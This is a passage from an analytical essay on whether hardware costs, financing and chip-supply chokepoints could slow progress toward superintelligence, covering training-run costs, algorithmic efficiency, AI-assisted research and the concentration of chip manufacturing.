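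Training runs can't keep getting longer, because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that trains one model for years will finish behind a rival that started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. Three-month runs that got 1.4 times longer each year would last a year by about 2030. If they stopped lengthening then, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, even if developers kept adding chips as fast as before.

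The same calculation in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives slower growth, with spending rising 2.6-fold, FLOP per dollar 1.35-fold, and compute 3.5-fold. If that spending figure leaves out longer training runs, those runs would explain nearly all of the difference from Epoch AI's rate. In both calculations, spending contributes about three times as much to compute growth as better chips do.

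### What the largest runs cost in 2026

Developers seldom publish the cost of a run, so researchers estimate it from the compute. The largest run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though newer models have probably used more. One estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, puts Anthropic's model Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts, enough to power about 200,000 H100s, which can together do 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

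A developer keeps its chips after a training run ends, so researchers estimate the run's cost by counting only the part of the chips' life that it used. At $30,000 each, 200,000 H100s cost $6 billion. If they last five years, a three-month run uses a twentieth of their life, which is worth $300 million, and electricity adds about $30 million.

This leaves out the rest of the data centre. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At those rates, using 300 megawatts for three months would cost about $640 million if the owner wrote everything off over five years. That figure is somewhat too high because buildings outlast chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure between the two, about $500 million in compute for a current frontier run, and projects that the next generation will cost $1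 billion to $10 billion.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) spread the cost of chips over their life in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* and found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. The full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), has a central estimate of 2.4-fold growth a year and also includes staff costs. Staff and chips each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and for Google's Gemini. Energy was only 2% to 6% of the total. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which still looks about right.

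Training costs may not have kept growing 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or only about a doubling each year. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, so the chart may be missing the most expensive runs.

A newcomer would need far more than the price of one run, because it would have to buy or rent the whole cluster and pay for experiments, failed attempts and the chips that serve its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

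### Where the trend leads

The table starts from a run that costs $500 million in 2026. The second and third columns continue the trends of 3.5-fold growth in cost and fivefold growth in compute. The last column shows how much compute the same $500 million would buy as chips improved.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | Compute (2026 = 1) | Compute if cost stays at $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
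| 2026 | $0.5 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | $1.8 billion | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2028 | $6 billion | 25 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | $21 billion | 125 | 3.3 |
| 2030 | $75 billion | 625 | 4.9 |
| 2031 | $260 billion | 3,100 | 7.3 |
| 2032 | $920 billion | 16,000 | 11 |
| 2033 | $3.2 trillion | 78,000 | 16 |

One per cent of world output is a little over $1 trillion, so the largest run would reach it around the end of 2032. The starting cost hardly affects this date. If the largest run of 2026 cost $1 billion, the date would come less than seven months sooner. The growth rate matters much more. If the cost grew 2.4-fold a year, the date would be about 2035, and at the twofold rate in Poleg's chart it would be about 2037.

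A 300-megawatt share of a data centre costs about $11 billion to build. If the value of the chips and buildings behind the largest training run kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would reach 1% of world output in about 2031, sooner than the cost of the run itself would.

If spending on training runs stopped growing, compute would double only as fast as price-performance does, every 1.7 years instead of about every five months. Even that rate may slow, because chipmakers pay for their research out of sales.

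Growth wouldn't drop to that rate immediately, because each year's purchases add to the chips that companies already own. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. With chips improving 49% a year, the computing power they add should grow about 2.5-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds in chip sales. If spending then stayed flat, the total stock of computing power would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, ignoring chips that wear out.

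### Few can pay, and investors can stop

Premise 3 of the inevitability argument is that more and more actors will be able to build superintelligence. So far, computing power has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a training run costs $75 billion in 2030, very few companies will be able to pay for one.

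Many more developers will be able to pay for a training run of today's size. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and, extrapolating, expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better software also makes it cheaper to match an older model. Whether this is enough for premise 3 to hold depends on how much compute superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

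The companies that can afford frontier training must also keep choosing to pay for it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, a range that EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also gives. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of outside capacity, not a lack of money.

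Their own earnings can't pay for growth like this much longer. Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle is growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing about 23%. On those trends, spending overtakes cash in the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter. After that, the companies have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, by the Reuters journalists Murugaboopathy and Dogra, reports a similar gap in forecasts. Analysts expect the five companies' annual capital spending to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but their operating cash flow to rise by only $340 billion.

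The five companies have already begun borrowing to fill the gap. They sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian news site LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The article also reports a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover. Investors have started to react. Alphabet, which owns Google, lost more than 12% of its market value on the first trading day after its latest results.

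Anthropic is more exposed than any of these companies. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion, so growth slowed from about 150% to 45% a quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* explains that the company can easily meet its commitments if exponential growth continues, but could struggle if demand is close to saturation.

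OpenAI has backed away from a larger run before. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a very large model that disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5's pretraining, which is the first and usually largest phase of training. So a developer can choose a smaller run when a larger one doesn't seem worth the money. But OpenAI's reason was commercial and the pause was short, since the runs of 2026 are probably the largest yet. Investors who lost interest in AI could also come back, so a funding slump would be more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it.

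### Why the money might last long enough

Revenue has so far grown about as fast as training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A $500 million training run costs about half a per cent of that. If revenue stayed at $105 billion while training costs followed the trend, one run would cost a full year's revenue soon after 2030. If revenue kept growing as fast as costs, runs would never become harder to afford.

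The two companies' revenue can't keep tripling every year for long in an economy like today's. You and Bye calculate that at that rate it would equal the current world economy in about six years. They use the calculation to show that either revenue growth slows before then or AI will have changed the whole economy, and they don't consider it a reasonable forecast. Someone who argues that superintelligence is inevitable needs the second outcome if revenue alone is to pay for rising training spending into the 2030s.

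Companies can also borrow against revenue they don't have yet. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, it was earning less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since put up nearly $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). $34.5 billion of this pays for Google-designed AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, backs $30 billion of that debt. The remaining $4.5 billion is unbacked and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest.

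Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The lenders plan similar deals for more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028, which at $38 billion a gigawatt would be about $760 billion of data centres. However, Broadcom and Google are backing the debts of their own customers, with Google giving similar support to the data centre loans. A fall in demand for AI would hurt both borrowers and guarantors, just when lenders needed the guarantees.

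Governments could pay for more than private investors would. They already spend over 2% of world output on their armed forces, so a state that saw superintelligence as a weapon might accept a cost that no company board would. State funding would make the trend easier to afford, but a cabinet or legislature would have to approve the money and could refuse.

The most serious difficulty for the cost argument is that spending has to rise only until someone builds a system that can automate further AI research or earn enough to pay for its successors. After that, spending could level off without changing the outcome.

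Companies have also bought much of the hardware already, and they would still have it if investors stopped paying for more in 2029. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s. If its owner used the whole site for a single year-long run, at 40% of full speed, the run would use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is thirty times the estimate for Mythos, and it would require no new chips. Giving up all other uses of the site for a year would be an enormous sacrifice, though, and no one knows whether thirty times as much compute would be enough for superintelligence.

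### Forecasts of a slowdown before 2030

Several forecasters expect compute to grow more slowly from about 2028 or 2029. The simplest argument is that the leading developers can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and their share has been growing. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years, and sooner if other leading developers grow as quickly.

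Once the leading developers have little compute left to take from the rest of the industry, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world would have to more than double its annual spending on AI hardware each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with chips getting better. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop without that acceleration, because chips would still improve and developers could train new models on the compute they had.

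Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of training methods, and the compute available for experiments determines how fast those methods improve. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

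They then apply this rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. To test their forecasting model, they compare large and small models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and find roughly the predicted relationship, with some levelling off at the top.

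The weakness of this forecast is its assumption that compute, not research labour, limits how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. But AI that does AI research is the main route by which superintelligence might arrive without much more hardware, so their result isn't evidence against that route. The spending projections also predate the revenue growth of 2026.

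Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, forecasts a gentler slowdown. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the largest training run grows nearly fourfold a year, from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028, and then about 2.2-fold a year, to 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep up the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in compute. Developers would also run out of natural text to train on at around the same time.

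Forecasts like these have been wrong before. *AI and Compute*, a paper by Lohn and Musser for a Georgetown University research centre, said that a slowdown "may have already begun", partly because training was so expensive. The record at the time dated from 2020, and the compute behind leading language models has since grown about 10,000-fold. Investors were willing to pay far more than they had before. Another surprise of that size is harder to imagine now, because increasing today's capital spending a further hundredfold would take most of the world's output.

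## How far does better software make up for scarce hardware?

Developers keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and so far they have done so faster than engineers have improved chips. This algorithmic progress is the main objection to every argument that hardware will hold AI back. At recent rates, if chips stopped improving entirely, the cost of today's AI would take only about a year longer to fall a hundredfold. That estimate assumes methods would improve just as fast without better chips, but they would probably improve more slowly.

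### How researchers measure progress in methods

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train on more text. Researchers describe the pattern with a formula known as a scaling law, and a common version is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

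Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from training runs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applies this idea across time. They fitted scaling laws to 103 transformers (the design behind today's language models) and 127 models of other designs. In their formula, each later year multiplies a model's effective size and data, so a newer model performs like an older one that was larger and trained on more text. They estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The transformer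 alone made training about seven times more efficient, which was a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Researchers call the compute saving from a better method a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs a quarter of that, the gain is fourfold. The new method's gain might be much lower in a smaller run.

### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

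Later estimates of efficiency gains cluster around threefold a year. Epoch AI has estimated that pretraining efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months, or triples each year, and its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives the same rate for the falling cost of developing a model. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares several such estimates and questions what they measure.

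In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the price of running a model, not of training it. They collected the cost of running models on three sets of test questions from April 2024 to October 2025, including 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Among the models that gave the best scores for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

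Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, and some from sellers cutting their margins. To remove the effect of margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. Rates varied widely around this average, though. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. On a test of software engineering, they had too little data to rule out zero progress.

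If software improves threefold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 × 1.49 = 4.47 a year. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, it takes ln 100 / ln g years to fall a hundredfold.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Years to a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Software and chips both improve | 4.47-fold | 3.1 |
| Chips frozen | 3-fold | 4.2 |
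| Software frozen | 1.49-fold | 11.5 |
| Chips frozen, software slows to 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |

A training run that costs $500 million today would therefore cost $5 million in about three years, or in a little over four if chips stopped improving. The delay would be far longer if software stopped improving instead.

These figures assume that both rates stay constant and apply equally to every ability, which the spread in prices makes doubtful. They also leave out staff, who don't get cheaper. The most important assumption is in the second row, where software keeps improving at the same rate after chips stop improving. If software progress instead slowed to 1.5-fold a year, as in the last row, the hundredfold fall would take about as long as it would if chips kept improving and software stopped.

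### Savings that appear only in large training runs

The best evidence against independence comes from an attempt to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes since the designs of the early 2010s gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total was under a hundredfold.

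Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found most of the missing gain. Before transformers, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which a small model can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If that trend continues up to about 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, switching to an early transformer gives a gain of about 350-fold. A better way of dividing compute between parameters and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of all the progress the researchers could account for, which was 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year.

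In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved just twentyfold in a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than chips. If this is right, the threefold rate applies mainly to developers who were also increasing their compute, and small developers gained much less from the same ideas. That would weaken premise 3, the claim that more and more actors will be able to build superintelligence. It would also suggest that the price of a fixed ability may fall more and more slowly, because each improvement reduces the compute needed to reach it, and the next method helps less at that smaller scale. The slow fall in the price of low scores fits this pattern, though it could have other causes.

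The result is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion, so small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the 350-fold figure a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Their study ends in 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length, a change that other researchers have estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

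Even if the extrapolation is correct, software might keep improving on frozen hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI that improves its own software could set off runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips. He accepts that efficiency gains look larger when compute is growing, but he thinks the distortion is small if companies compare each model with last year's. In an example with invented numbers, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP with the previous year's methods, a 3.3-fold gain. At the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods would have given only a 2.5-fold gain.

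If the threefold rate shrank in the same proportion, it would drop to 2.25-fold, and the hundredfold fall in cost would take 5.7 years instead of 4.2, a modest delay. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different situations. Gundlach and colleagues compare tiny runs with large ones. A developer that could get no more chips would still have its current large clusters, and could still use every method that works at that scale. It would lose only the savings that appear at larger scales. Taking chips away from developers would therefore slow software progress much more than refusing to sell them new ones.

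### Do discoveries need large experiments?

Scarce chips could also slow software progress by making better methods harder to find. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024 on experiments, rather than on final training runs or serving customers. A researcher with few chips may discard a method that looks mediocre in a small test but works well in a large one. Some such methods might even make small models worse.

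The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is evidence on the other side. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. From May 2024 to mid-2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is roughly a fivefold gain each year with no increase in compute. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the labour for the whole improvement would have cost less than $1 million, though METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

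So people can find many improvements without a large data centre. But the volunteers were tuning one small model to one target, and the contest rewards faster code as well as methods that need fewer operations. Nor can we tell from the contest how many methods they would have missed because those methods help only large models. Real laboratories have also done well with modest compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained the best open model of its time with a tenth of the compute used to train its nearest open rival.

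Scarce chips would probably slow the search for better methods without stopping it, but nobody has measured by how much. The delay would be serious if methods improve 1.5-fold a year and almost nonexistent if they improve threefold.

### OpenAI's pretraining since early 2026

New data from OpenAI have made software progress look much faster than it did before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of the company's models when predicting its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

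In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A scaling law would instead predict that loss falls by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate.

The acceleration stands out partly because so little had happened before it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4's loss after almost three years. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power it already had for larger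 runs. If this is right, most of the acceleration came from clearing a backlog and won't last.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a lesser extent, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The measurements may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a worry that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later pace look more exceptional, though the switch came too early to produce a break in 2026. The test set is also small.

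Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use better methods, so even a perfectly measured loss curve couldn't show how far software makes up for hardware. The curve also misses much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which models attempt tasks and developers reward success.

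The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, so these gains still depend on hardware.

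According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. Other companies had passed that level in 2025 with less capable models. Anthropic's strongest models may have come from much larger runs, but a good deal of recent progress didn't require record amounts of compute.

### AI systems as AI researchers

If AI can do AI research, software could improve much faster than threefold a year. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks to find out whether this had begun. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on easily measured tasks, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a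 plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. It thought new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from speeding up further. This finding challenges the hardware arguments more than any other from 2026. But Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

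The public evidence also fits a different explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration came from a one-time change that OpenAI had made earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by 14 a year afterwards. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this first acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. About a year later, the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models increased by a similar amount. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be the reason for Anthropic's either. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that doesn't rule out a one-time change, because OpenAI's lasted too. METR may be able to tell which explanation is right from the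 evidence that Anthropic withheld.

More direct measurements show that AI does a large but uneven part of the work and is still far from automating research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) that its agents completed rose from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data show much slower growth than popular forecasts predicted, at least for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time.

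METR (2026) also tested whether agents could improve methods that people had already refined. It gave six models a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun and up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training only about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. They were cheaper than people on small budgets, but people were better value as spending rose. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the test in July.

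Pachocki thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, as results in mathematics did in 2026. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A model can prove a theorem using little compute beyond its own reasoning, but a new training method needs test runs. He argues, however, that researchers have often overlooked simple insights for years. If many such insights remain, AI could find them with relatively few chips.

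AI agents that do research also need chips. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Replacing people with agents removes a shortage of skilled labour but increases demand for the chips that experiments need. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between running more agents and running more experiments until its agents became more efficient.

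### Cheap copies and new frontiers

Better methods let people reproduce existing abilities with less hardware, and the copies spread fast. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card at the end of 2025 trailed the frontier by a year or less on several broad measures. Anyone with a good gaming computer could soon use abilities that had recently required a data centre, and no government can easily recall a model that people have downloaded.

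Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A small model may need only one chip to run but thousands to train. Developers can also improve small models by training them on the output of larger ones (distillation). Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason that the price of high benchmark scores fell so fast. If so, the cheaper models depend on someone having paid to train the larger ones. The same study found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, even as the price of reaching any given score fell sharply, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

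The leading developers use better methods too. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the largest run's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. In the 3.1 years it takes for today's frontier to become a hundred times cheaper to match, the frontier would advance about 4,000-fold. A newcomer could then afford what the leaders had in 2026 and still be far behind them.

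If training compute stopped growing, leading developers could advance only through better methods. When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a thousandfold gain takes 2.6 years. With methods alone, it would take 6.3 years at threefold a year, or 17 years if the rate fell to 1.5-fold. Halting the growth of training compute would delay that gain by roughly four to fourteen years. Removing chips that developers already have would delay it further by shrinking their largest training runs and making better methods harder to find.

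## How concentrated is the making of AI chips, and why?

Anyone who wanted to halt the growth of computing power would have to deal with only a few companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced chips, and three firms dominate the market for the memory used with them. So Dally was wrong, at least about hardware, when he told the Senate that no company controls a chokepoint.

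### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs the Rubin chip, part of its 2026 generation, and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC uses ASML's machines to print the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into chips and joins them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from another supplier. A cloud company installs the finished product in a data centre and may rent it to a developer such as OpenAI.

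The table lists the main suppliers at each step. The times are rough, and most are inferences from how long today's suppliers took.

| Step | Main suppliers | Their share | Time a rival would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Large majority of AI compute | A few years |
| EUV machines | ASML | All | Probably over a decade |
| EUV optics | Zeiss | All of ASML's | Probably over a decade |
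| Fabrication | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips | 2–4 years per fab for an experienced firm, far longer for a newcomer |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all | Several years per fab |
| Packaging | TSMC | Nearly every major AI chip | Perhaps 2–3 years for an experienced firm |
| Cloud ownership | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% of AI compute | Depends on money and chip deliveries |

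Design is the manufacturing step most open to newcomers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five large designers, and two of them, Google and Amazon, started out in other businesses. Design is still expensive, though. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern cites a 2012 estimate that a complex 14 nm chip would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. Hundreds of engineers spent five years designing Intel's Pentium 4, which was much simpler than today's chips. Competition among designers does little to make supply more secure, because Nvidia, Google and AMD all have TSMC make their chips.

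TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the think tank CNAS in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). Its share of revenue from all contract chipmaking, which includes cheap chips made on old processes, was lower, at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and the Chinese firm SMIC had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which is also the source for TSMC's revenue share.

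TSMC, Intel and Samsung can all make advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market early in 2026, before TSMC did. But they lack outside customers. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* explains that a designer needs years to get a chip working on another company's process, and that manufacturing is a small part of the cost of a finished system. Few designers will risk a late or faulty product to save a little on each chip.

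Memory also comes from only a few suppliers. HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. More than twenty significant companies made DRAM in the 1990s, but repeated slumps bankrupted most of them. The main survivors are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

TSMC also does most of the packaging, mounting the processor and its memory together on one base. Nearly every major AI chip uses its method, CoWoS. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in 2023, but TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity considerably, so packaging seems easier to expand than fabrication. Even so, analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million, reportedly because CoWoS capacity was short.

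At the last step, a newcomer needs money and chips more than rare skills. CoreWeave, for example, is far smaller than Google or Microsoft but rents computing power to OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chip designs. But owners and users are often different companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google and Meta use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

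AI compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and focuses a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest detail it can print follows a simple rule:

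smallest feature = k × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process. The best machines before extreme ultraviolet (EUV) used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and had an NA of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33. Dividing wavelength by NA gives 143 nanometres for the older machines and 41 for EUV, so at the same k, EUV prints details about 3.5 times finer.

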